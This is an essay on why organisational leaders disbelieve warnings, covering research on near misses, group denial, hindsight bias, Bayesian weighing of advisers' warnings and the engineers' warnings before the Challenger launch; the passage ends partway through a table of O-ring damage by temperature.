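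Insecure managers may find it easier to learn from people they don't compete with. Tanya Menon and Jeffrey Pfeffer argued in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (2003) that managers often value knowledge from outside the company more than knowledge from inside. One of their two case studies was Fresh Choice, a restaurant chain whose managers admired a rival called Zoopa. After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa, its managers took less interest in what Zoopa's people knew, although that knowledge hadn't changed. Menon and Pfeffer's first explanation is that managers look enterprising when they learn from a competitor, but have to concede that a colleague was ahead when they learn from one. Their second is that managers can easily examine inside knowledge and see its flaws, while outside knowledge is scarce and seems special.

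This evidence is fairly indirect. It comes from case studies and surveys of managers, and it concerns good ideas rather than unwelcome warnings. It also seems to conflict with Turner's finding that organisations dismiss complaints from outsiders before a disaster. The outsiders' status may explain the difference, since Turner's outsiders were often members of the public, while the outsiders whom managers admire are competitors. If so, managers could take the engineer's finding about the battery more seriously from a consultant than from her, even though the consultant learned everything about the battery from her.

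### Near misses

A leader may also dismiss a warning because nothing happened the last few times, which can look like evidence against it. A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that near misses tend to reassure people, although in principle a near miss should be worrying.

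In one of their studies, participants judged a manager who had launched an unmanned spacecraft without looking into a possible design flaw. The manager made the same decision in all three versions of the story, but the outcome differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the loss.

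Another study asked participants to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on or stop and wait as a dust storm approached. Everyone received the same odds that the storm would wreck the rover, but some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. These participants judged the risk to be lower and were more likely to drive on. The odds already accounted for the earlier storms, so the good record should have made no difference.

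The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss that looked like a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions after one that looked like a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and in groups with different amounts of real experience of the hazard. Whoever describes a near miss to a leader can therefore influence what the leader concludes from it.

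The launch director's nine flights are even weaker evidence than a near miss. The destruct system's battery matters only if the rocket strays, and none of the nine rockets did, so the flights would have looked the same if the battery had been dead every time. They show that the rocket usually stays on course, which nobody disputed. After many such reassuring experiences, an organisation can slide into what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a known fault as ordinary.

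### When everyone prefers not to know

The causes of disbelief discussed so far act on individuals, but the economist Roland Bénabou showed in *Groupthink* (2013) how a whole organisation of reasonably sensible people can dismiss a warning that all of them have seen. His model assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones. When a bad sign appears, each person can either accept it or explain it away and stay hopeful.

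A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The staff of a company learn of a sign that their project is dangerous. Each can face the facts and stop working on it, or deny them and carry on. If the project were sound and everyone carried on, each person would gain 10. In fact it's unsound, and if everyone carries on each will lose 10. A fifth of each person's result depends on their own choice and four-fifths on everyone else's. While they wait, they feel 15% of whatever they expect to happen, and anyone in denial fully believes that the project is sound. One employee's payoffs are then:

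| | Others face the facts | Others deny them |
|---|---|---|
| She faces the facts | 0 | −8 − 1.2 = −9.2 |
| She denies them | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | −10 + 1.5 = −8.5 |

If her colleagues face the facts, she is better off facing them too. Denial would give her pleasant hopes worth 1.5, but she would lose 2 by working on a bad project. In general, facing bad news is worthwhile when the better decision is worth more than the lost peace of mind.

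If her colleagues are in denial, denial becomes the better choice for her too. They will carry on and do most of the damage whatever she does. By facing the facts she still avoids her own share of the loss, which is 2, but she gives up her hopes and has to live with the dread of what the others are about to do. The dread lowers her payoff by another 1.2. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, and Bénabou calls this mutually assured delusion. The company can settle into general realism or general denial, and nobody in either state has a reason to change alone, although all of them would be far better off with realism (a payoff of 0 instead of −8.5).

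Let *G* be the gain if the project is sound, *L* the loss if it isn't, *a* the share of the result that depends on her own choice, and *s* the strength of her feelings about the future. When others are realists, she prefers denial if *sG* > *aL*, and when they are deniers, she prefers it if *s*(*G* + (1 − *a*)*L*) > *aL*. The extra term, *s*(1 − *a*)*L*, is the dread that other people's recklessness would cause her.

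Denial is contagious only if it harms others. If the bad news were merely that the project will earn less than people had hoped, someone on the project would still benefit from her colleagues' work. She would have something to look forward to even after facing the facts, and their denial would make her own less attractive.

In this version, whether a larger danger makes people face the facts depends on how much influence they have over the outcome. The employee in the example would face the facts, even if those around her were in denial, if the potential loss were above about 19. But if only 1% of the result depended on her, she would stay in denial however large the loss, because facing it would bring her a great deal of dread and change almost nothing. A chief executive, whose choice might determine most of the outcome, has a much stronger reason to be realistic, but may also have far more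 to hope for if the project is sound, which encourages denial. Bénabou finds that in hierarchies both realism and delusion spread from leaders to subordinates, because subordinates' fortunes depend heavily on what their leaders do.

The model also explains why an organisation might sincerely promise to protect dissenters and then punish them. Before there is any bad news, the staff would all vote for a rule that protects people who bring it, because it could keep the company realistic and save each of them 8.5 if the project turns out to be unsound. Once the sign has appeared and everyone is in denial, a dissenter who convinces one employee makes her worse off, taking her from −8.5 to −9.2. If it's already too late for her to stop, the dissenter takes her to −11.5, because she now expects the loss and can't reduce it. She and her colleagues would rather the dissenter kept quiet, so the promise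 is most tempting to break when a dissenter needs it. A dissenter who could convince everybody at once, in time to stop, would make them all better off, but people usually change their minds one at a time.

Bénabou's model shows that motivated denial is possible, but not how common it is. From outside, it looks the same as an honest mistake, because in both cases the leader has the warning and doesn't believe it. The difference shows when the leader could get better evidence. Someone who is honestly mistaken should welcome another fifty battery tests, while someone in denial has a reason not to order them.

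### From students to chief executives

These findings come mostly from students and ordinary managers making imaginary decisions, because nobody can run an experiment in which chief executives decide whether to risk a real catastrophe. Researchers on the deaf effect defend this practice by arguing that experienced people process information in much the same way as students. They have some evidence, since the auditor's standing had nearly the same effect on executive master's students as on younger ones. Sarens and Nuijten also mention a comparison of managers and students by Chang and Ho (2004), in which senior managers in particular tended to press on and disregard unfavourable information when a project was nearly finished, as a rocket is a week before launch.

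The experiments probably understate the problem in some ways. Participants in the Belgian versions had "inherited" the software project, so they weren't defending their own decision, whereas a chief executive has often championed the project for years. Students who spend a few minutes remembering a time when they had power are also a weak substitute for someone whose staff have deferred to them for a decade.

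In other ways the experiments may overstate it. Participants had only a page of text about an auditor they'd never met, so they had to rely heavily on the description of the auditor. A real director can question the engineer, ask a second expert or order more tests. A director also has more at stake than a participant offered a dollar for guessing someone's weight, but it's unclear whether high stakes make people listen better. In Bénabou's model, a larger potential loss gives people more reason to act on bad news, but also more reason not to look at it.

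Studies of real cases help only a little. Sarens and Nuijten collected eleven cases from internal auditors who felt that managers had ignored them. The auditors chose the cases from memory and were the only people who described them. Such cases can show what the deaf effect looks like in a company, but not how often it occurs or whether the managers had good reasons for ignoring the auditors.

The replication record is mixed. The effect of the auditor's standing has appeared in at least three samples, but all were based on Nuijten and Keil's scenario, and the Belgian researchers dropped 44 of their 147 usable participants for misremembering what they had read. In the research on power, *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), which repeated ten psychology studies at about twenty universities, failed to replicate a finding that people who recalled having power became worse at seeing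 another person's perspective. Tost and colleagues used the same kind of recall exercise, and See and colleagues cite the original finding in support of their hypothesis. The failed replication doesn't refute the link between power and ignoring advice, which also appeared in a survey where coworkers rated real colleagues. But that survey shows only a correlation, and people who take little advice may be more likely to gain power or to feel powerful.

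## How much should a leader believe a warning?

In most experiments on the deaf effect, the auditor who warns that a project is in trouble is right. In practice, though, most of the warnings a leader receives are not followed by disaster. Some disbelief is therefore justified, but it is hard to say how much.

### Judging from the wreckage

Perrow observed that inquiries examine only the systems that failed. In a large organisation, they will usually find that someone had worried about the right thing, even if people had raised the same worry before fifty successful launches. This makes leaders seem less responsive to warnings than they are, because inquiries leave out the false alarms that leaders rightly ignored. They also tend to miss the warnings that leaders heeded. The US intelligence analyst Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed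 even inside the government, because people can rarely prove that a forecast prevented a disaster.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people see the evidence. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students' accounts ended by saying which outcome had occurred, often falsely. In one group, students who hadn't read an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who had read an outcome rated it likelier than those who hadn't, by 11 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as catastrophes usually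 do.

Fischhoff then told other students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, and the difference shrank only to 9 points. It was about the same when students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know. That task is close to what investigators do when they judge what a launch director should have thought. If hindsight doubles the odds, a battery failure that a fair judge would have given a 17% chance before the launch will seem, after the crash, to have had a 29% chance.

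Hindsight also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who read that the British had won thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won thought this fairly irrelevant. Some revision is legitimate, because people do learn something about the battery from a crash, but it is a mistake to assume that the director could have known it beforehand.

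Replication results are mixed here too. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 attempt with 890 participants that reproduced the effect and two later attempts that didn't.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described the problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of why the Japanese attack of 1941 surprised the United States. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger amount of evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she writes that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", though before it the same signal has several possible meanings. In the retrospective *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff says the book strongly influenced his experiments and credits it with showing how hindsight led people to blame the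 Navy's commander, Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals buried in noise.

Two battery failures are easy to miss in an archive full of sticking valves and drifting sensors, so failing to connect them is understandable. It is harder to excuse once the engineer has written a memo that picks out the failures and explains what they mean. But the director must weigh her memo against other people's memos about the valves and sensors, most of which turn out to be wrong.

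### Are some failures inevitable?

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can end intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms made after one failure decay before the next. He blamed the major failures mainly on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and less on analysts who miss relevant facts.

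Remedies also have side effects. An essay on the attacks of 11 September 2001, published by E-IR, summarises the ones Betts described. If analysts assume the worst about every threat, leaders become less sensitive to the real ones. If several advisers argue for different views, leaders can choose the one that suits the policy they already prefer. If an organisation appoints a devil's advocate to oppose the prevailing opinion, leaders may dismiss an objection because they know someone had to make it. Betts concluded that people have to learn to tolerate some disasters.

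Even if some failures are inevitable, a particular disaster may have been easy to prevent, and Betts accepted that modest reforms could make failures less frequent. The E-IR essay takes the inevitability argument too far. It calls the 2001 attacks "probably inevitable", but also says that two presidents and their advisers understood the threat, and that the government had raised its guard successfully before the millennium and didn't do so again in the summer of 2001. If that's right, the government could have repeated a precaution that had already worked.

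Intelligence officers have also said that uncertain warnings can be useful. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* grants that prediction is difficult but argues that analysts can still reduce surprise and tell policymakers what is uncertain. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue that analysts should assess uncertainty, because trying to eliminate it does harm. Wohlstetter had earlier concluded from Pearl Harbor that plans must work without certainty.

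Betts's argument also applies less well to engineering than to war. An enemy hides its plans and may change them if it learns they have been discovered. A battery fault isn't deliberately hidden and doesn't change when an engineer finds it, so anyone who doubts the engineer can check by shaking fifty more batteries.

### How often are internal reports right?

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million internal reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells reporting systems, and the data come from its customers. At the median organisation, investigators substantiated 44% of the allegations they reached a verdict on, down from 46% the year before. This figure counts partly correct allegations as substantiated and excludes cases with too little information to decide.

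These rates vary by subject. Across all organisations combined, investigators substantiated 64% of health and safety reports but only 16% of reports of retaliation. The highest rate, 83%, was for imminent threats to people, animals or property. That category includes assaults and threats of assault, which are much easier to confirm than a design flaw, so its rate may be a poor guide to warnings of catastrophe.

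A leader can't use the 44% to judge how far to trust a warning of catastrophe. Nearly half of the reports concern workplace conduct, such as harassment or incivility. Most of the reports allege something that has already happened, so an investigator can look for witnesses and records. The engineer claims that the battery has a 17% chance of failing, and one successful flight would neither confirm nor refute that. Misconduct is also common, whereas fatal flaws are rare, and a warning about something rare is more likely to be false even when it comes from someone just as careful. Judging by the figures, though, managers who treat staff complaints as mostly noise are probably wrong about ordinary complaints.

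### The same words from two advisers

How much a warning should change a leader's mind depends on how often the adviser warns when there is a flaw and how often they warn when there isn't one. Bayes' rule combines these two rates with how likely a flaw seemed before the warning.

Suppose 1% of launches have a fatal flaw. A cautious adviser warns before 90% of the flawed launches and 30% of the sound ones. Another adviser, who favours launching, warns before 60% of the flawed launches and only 2% of the sound ones. A delay costs 1 and lets technicians find and repair any flaw, while a disaster costs 50. Over 10,000 launches, of which 100 are flawed, the figures are:

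| | Cautious adviser | Adviser who favours launching |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings before flawed launches | 90 | 60 |
| Warnings before sound launches | 2,970 | 198 |
| Chance of a flaw after a warning | 2.9% | 23% |
| Chance of a flaw after no warning | 0.14% | 0.41% |
| Total cost if every warning causes a delay | 3,560 | 2,258 |

If "Don't launch" means a 3% chance of disaster when one adviser says it and a 23% chance when another does, a director has good reason to react more strongly to the second adviser, even if both are equally honest.

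The director should delay whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 50, or 2%. After a warning from the cautious adviser, the chance is 2.9%. The expected loss from launching is then 0.029 × 50, or about 1.5, compared with 1 for delaying. So the director should delay after every such warning, even though 97 of every 100 are false and the launch would probably be fine.

The example also shows why judging warnings only by studying failures is misleading. If the director ignored the cautious adviser, 100 rockets would be lost, and inquiries would find that the adviser had warned about 90 of them. The adviser's record would look excellent because the inquiries would leave out the 2,970 warnings about sound rockets.

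### Crying wolf

A director who delays for each of the cautious adviser's warnings is following the right policy, but it won't feel that way. There is a 55% chance that the first 20 warnings are all false. If they are, the director will have delayed 20 times with no benefit, and customers will have noticed the delays.

Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose the director starts out 80% sure that the adviser is as good as the table says. The alternative is that the adviser warns before 30% of launches, whether or not they are flawed. Twenty false alarms in a row should lower the director's confidence only to 73%, because a good adviser would often produce such a run. The next warning would still imply a 2.4% chance of a flaw, so the director should delay again. That chance would fall below 2% only after 67 consecutive false alarms. An adviser who is as good as the table says has about a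 one in seven chance of starting with a run that long, and would then lose the director's trust through bad luck.

In practice, trust probably declines much faster. In the deaf effect experiments, a reputation for false alarms was one reason participants took an auditor less seriously, and they had no table showing how many false alarms to expect.

A warning that works can also look like a false alarm. If the technicians replace the battery as a precaution and throw the old one away, nobody learns whether it would have failed. A footnote in Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* quotes the historian Avi Shlaim on the military version. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is lost, the analysts have succeeded even though their prediction was wrong. Betts also mentions an Israeli chief of staff who lost credibility after expecting an attack in May 1973 that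 never came.

### The value of a biased adviser

In the table, the adviser who favours launching misses 40 of the 100 flaws but is still the more useful of the two. Ignoring all advice would cost 5,000. Listening to the cautious adviser saves 1,440 of that, and listening to the other saves 2,742. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed more generally in 1985 that a perfectly rational leader will sometimes seek out advice that leans towards what the leader already favours. Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that a biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation tells the leader something that a neutral adviser can't. For example, a head of sales usually wants to launch, so their recommendation to postpone is strong evidence of a serious problem.

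Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's model and worked out whose warnings a leader would ignore. Suppose a project is worth 4 + *x* to the leader, where *x* is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10 and only the adviser knows it. An adviser with the same interests warns when *x* is below −4, which is exactly when the leader would lose by going ahead. An adviser who dislikes the project, and values it at only −5 + *x*, warns whenever *x* is below 5, which is three-quarters of the time. The leader believes this second adviser's warning but knows that the adviser would also have given it about a good project. When *x* is below 5, it averages −2.5, so the project is still worth 1.5 to the leader on average, and the leader goes ahead.

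This result depends on how bad the disaster is, so it doesn't give leaders a general excuse to surround themselves with enthusiasts. Suppose the loss is 500 instead of 50, so that the director should delay whenever the chance of a flaw is above 0.2%. If the adviser who favours launching gives no warning, the chance is still 0.41%, so the director should delay whatever that adviser says. If the cautious adviser gives no warning, the chance falls to 0.14%, which is low enough to launch. A leader facing ordinary risks gains most from an adviser whose warnings are good evidence of a flaw, but when the risk is catastrophic, it matters more that the adviser's silence is good evidence of safety.

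Leaders also have a reason to keep an adviser who disagrees with them. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who want the same outcome as the leader but start with different opinions. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to look for evidence, but reveals less of what they find. On balance, the leader does best with an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

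### Why honest advisers hold back

Advisers know that leaders make these inferences. In *Political Correctness* (2001), the economist Stephen Morris showed that even an adviser who cares only about good decisions may therefore hide the truth.

In Morris's model, the decision-maker can't tell whether an adviser is honest or always pushes the same way. Applied to launches, the worry would be that the adviser is someone who opposes them all. To see how the model works, suppose that flaws are as likely as not, that an honest adviser's information is right 90% of the time, and that the director is 80% sure that this adviser is honest. If honest advisers report truthfully and biased ones always warn, then:

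- Advising a launch raises the director's confidence in the adviser to 100%, since a biased adviser would never do it.
- A warning that proves right lowers it slightly, to 78%.
- A warning that proves wrong lowers it to 29%.

So the adviser loses credibility by warning, even when the warning is correct, and the director gives the next warning less weight. A warning from an adviser the director trusts completely raises the director's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to 90%, while a warning from an adviser with 29% credibility raises it only to 57%. An honest adviser who expects a more important decision next year therefore has a reason to keep quiet about this one.

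Morris shows that advisers who care enough about future influence end up conveying no information at all. Honest advisers avoid warning in order to look honest, so the director learns nothing from their approval, and wouldn't believe their warnings anyway. Milliken and colleagues found a different reason for silence, the fear of being labelled a troublemaker. Advisers in Morris's model stay silent only so that their later warnings will be believed, not because they worry about promotion or friendships.

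Ignoring reputations doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Morris points out that watching an adviser's record also restrains biased advisers and helps identify them, and that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. Bluntness isn't a reliable sign of honesty either. Chen and Ishida (2014) found conditions under which unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputation.

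In this model, a biased adviser wants something different from what the director wants. The cautious adviser in the table may want the same thing as the director and merely have a low threshold for speaking. But the director can't easily tell the two apart, and a cautious engineer who notices that the director listens more to enthusiasts may start to hold back some of her warnings. The director would then no longer be able to trust her silence, and that trust was what made her valuable for catastrophic risks.

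### What makes a warning more informative

A warning can be persuasive without being informative. In 2003 Andrew Natsios, head of the US aid agency, warned the Bush administration about the violence in Darfur. In Hidden Brain's radio programme *The Cassandra Curse*, Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings at King's College London, explains why the administration listened. Natsios had a forecast of how many people would die and satellite photographs of burning villages. He was also a Republican who had campaigned for the president, and he could explain how the crisis mattered to Christian voters. The forecast and photographs were evidence about Darfur. The rest made Natsios easier to believe but had little to do with whether his warning was true.

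Under Bayes' rule, a warning is informative if it would have been much less likely without the danger. Specific predictions often have this property. Suppose the engineer says that at least 5 of the next 50 batteries will fail the shaking test. If the true failure rate is 17%, as she thinks, she has a 94% chance of being right. If it is 2%, as the director thinks, she has a 0.3% chance. If the director initially gave her figure a 5% chance of being correct and her prediction comes true, the director should raise that to about 94%. If she had said only that the battery worried her, no test result could have settled the argument.

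A stated probability lets the leader weigh the risk against the consequences of delay. It also helps the adviser keep the leader's trust. If the cautious adviser says "there's a 3% chance of a fatal flaw" and the launch turns out to be sound, that is what everyone expected, so the leader has less reason to distrust the next warning. Writing the number down helps too, because people misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

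An adviser's track record is useful to a leader only if it shows both how often the adviser missed real trouble and how often the adviser warned of trouble that never came. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every prediction of war. "I was only wrong twice", the official said. That record is uninformative, because the official would have denied war in any year. No track record can exist for unprecedented catastrophes, which is one difficulty with the probabilities of human extinction that some AI researchers give. The best substitute is probably the adviser's record on smaller predictions in the same field.

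Warnings are also more informative if giving them takes effort or puts the sender at risk, because people with weak grounds won't bother. In NAVEX's data the median organisation substantiated 50% of reports from named people and 34% of anonymous ones. This fits, since giving one's name is a risk, though investigators can also question a named person more easily. But effort and risk also silence people with good grounds. Suppose a penalty for false alarms cuts the cautious adviser's warnings from 30% to 3% of sound launches, and from 90% to 45% of flawed ones. The chance of a flaw after a warning rises from 3% to 13%. If a disaster counts as a loss of 50, the director's total loss falls from 3,560 to 3,092. But if it counts as a loss of 500, launching becomes too risky even when the adviser is silent, so the advice is worthless. Requiring effort, such as running a test before raising the alarm,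 may do less damage than putting the adviser's standing at risk, since it is less of a burden on people who already have the evidence.

Weak warnings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. One cautious adviser's warning raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 3%. If a second, equally cautious adviser independently gives the same warning, the chance is 8%, and with a third it is 21%. If one cautious adviser and the adviser who favours launching both warn independently, it is 48%. But if the other advisers are only repeating what the first told them, the chance stays at 3%, however many there are. To find out whether the warnings are independent, a director should ask each adviser separately, before they have talked to one another, what they have seen for themselves.

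## What happened to the engineers' warnings before Challenger and Columbia?

NASA lost two space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven. In both cases engineers had worried about the part that failed. The inquiries published enough memos and transcripts to trace the engineers' warnings almost from person to person.

### Challenger's seals

Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift each shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joints slightly open, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. If both rings failed, burning gas would escape through the side of the rocket.

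The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* dates the trouble to a 1977 test, which showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote in 1979 that Thiokol's view of the design was "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to their memo, and Thiokol apparently never received a copy. In 1982 NASA officially stopped treating the second ring as a reliable backup, but managers at both organisations kept citing it as a reason the shuttle was safe to fly.

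In January 1985 a shuttle took off after a cold spell with its O-rings at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch so far. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between booster segments. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease behind the rings "black just like coal". Thiokol's engineers then squeezed a ring between two metal plates and moved the plates apart, roughly as the joint does at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test.

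For the next flight's safety review, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, took his superiors there an 18-page analysis that listed cold as a risk factor. By the time the review reached NASA headquarters, the analysis had shrunk to a single page that rated the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature.

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. A joint at the rocket's nozzle, of a different kind from those between segments, had just come back with its first ring burned through and its second damaged. Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem. Lund set one up three weeks later, but it struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October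 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the team with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had told anyone, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

NASA headquarters heard about the damaged rings at a briefing in August 1985. The presenters recommended faster work on the seals but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought the damage the presenters described should have led NASA to fix the problem before the next flight.

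Mulloy had meanwhile placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, which barred any launch until the problem was solved or someone justified an exception. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, who apparently never learned of this one. In December a Thiokol engineer wrote to the company's project director, asking him to get the problem closed in NASA's tracking system, although the seals were no better. The director passed the request to NASA four days later. When the commission asked the engineer why he had written, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's last launch, NASA staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

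### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for Challenger's launch the next morning. A Marshall manager asked whether Thiokol had concerns about the cold, and it did. That evening, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a telephone conference, which the Rogers Commission later reconstructed from testimony.

Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that such a rule might ground the shuttle until April. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He couldn't, and said only that the cold was "away from goodness".

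Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw nobody was listening. The most senior manager present told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. When they came back on the line, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol had muted its end during the discussion, so the people at NASA didn't know the engineers still objected.

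Lund later explained the change of mind by saying that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motor was ready to fly, but that night its managers felt they had to show it would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

This reversal of the burden of proof can change a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the danger. Suppose Lund thought there was a 10% chance of a fatal leak. That is far too high to allow a launch if Thiokol has to show that the motor is safe, but far too low to stop one if Thiokol has to show that the motor will fail.

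Nobody could have met the second standard, even knowing exactly what was about to happen. Five of the joints held the next day, as Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong.

### Who never heard

At about 11:30 that night Mulloy joined a call to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed ice on the launch pad and rough seas that would make it hard to recover the boosters. Mulloy didn't mention the seals. He testified that they were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. Aldrich, the launch director, the head of the Kennedy Space Center and Aldrich's superior, Jesse Moore, all told the Rogers Commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. Marshall's director heard at five in the morning that some people at Thiokol had at first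 opposed the launch, but he was outside the launch chain and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* that the reporting chain didn't require him to. Challenger took off at 11:38 that morning and broke apart 73 seconds later.

The launch director was sure that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the engineers' warning. The way NASA's managers handled other warnings that week is better evidence of what they would have done. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich that it couldn't assure him the ice on the pad was harmless. NASA's own engineers calculated that the ice would miss the shuttle, and Aldrich went ahead. But his team had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds, and even Hardy wouldn't have overruled a formal "no" from Thiokol.

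I think a clear recommendation against launching would have stopped Aldrich, but vaguer doubts probably wouldn't have. By midnight, an accurate report to him would have fallen somewhere between the two, because Thiokol had signed a recommendation to launch while most of its engineers still thought this was a mistake.

### Pressure, procedure or poor charts?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". The order of events supports this. Thiokol opposed launching until Marshall objected, and no new test result arrived during the half-hour break. Thiokol also had a contract to protect, and Boisjoly had warned in July that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the company didn't solve the seal problem.

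But this may not have been pressure in the usual sense. In its first call that afternoon, Thiokol had asked only to wait until noon or later, so launching on time would immediately save only a few hours. The senior manager who mentioned the hats said that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Nobody on the call seems to have thought they were risking lives to keep to the schedule. Hardy and Mulloy were confident on technical grounds, because they believed the second ring would hold if the first was slow to seal.

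Diane Vaughan set out to study Challenger as a case of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind when documents in the National Archives showed that managers had consistently followed NASA's own decision procedure. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes the resulting book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), as a revisionist account.

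The first is the normalisation of deviance. Whenever an O-ring came back damaged, engineers looked for the cause, made a change and approved the next flight. Because the shuttle kept returning, the damage came to seem normal, and engineers judged each new level of damage against the last. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, and experiments on near misses show a similar pattern. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule or making a reckless decision, because each step is small and justified in writing.

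The second is structural secrecy, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as poor communication within the layers of the agency's administration. Information can be lost between offices without anyone hiding it. When the 18 pages were reduced to one, for example, the missing 17 may have looked like detail that headquarters didn't need.

Vaughan's account explains why the engineers' case looked weak to people acting in good faith. NASA expected quantitative arguments, and Boisjoly had few numbers. Gas had also leaked past the first ring on a flight at 75°F, so leaks weren't limited to cold flights. Thiokol itself had called the risk "not desirable but … acceptable" after the cold flight of 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times, NASA officials told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", which wasn't an absurd conclusion given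 what they had seen that night.

The managers didn't follow every rule, though. Marshall should have reported the launch constraint and didn't. The motor's approved temperature range was also a problem. One of the NASA managers on the call believed it was 40°F to 90°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that he could see why NASA objected to a limit of 53°F, but not how it could accept a launch below 40°F. When he said so that night, Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which hardly changes overnight. McDonald called this asinine. I think McDonald's argument was the best anyone made that evening, because it relied on NASA's own limit and didn't require a theory about how rubber behaves in the cold. But he made it only to a few people in Florida, while Thiokol's line was on mute.

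Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blames the engineers' charts. The managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged seals, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, and a pattern appeared:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with heat damage or leaks in these seals |
|---|---|---|
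| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

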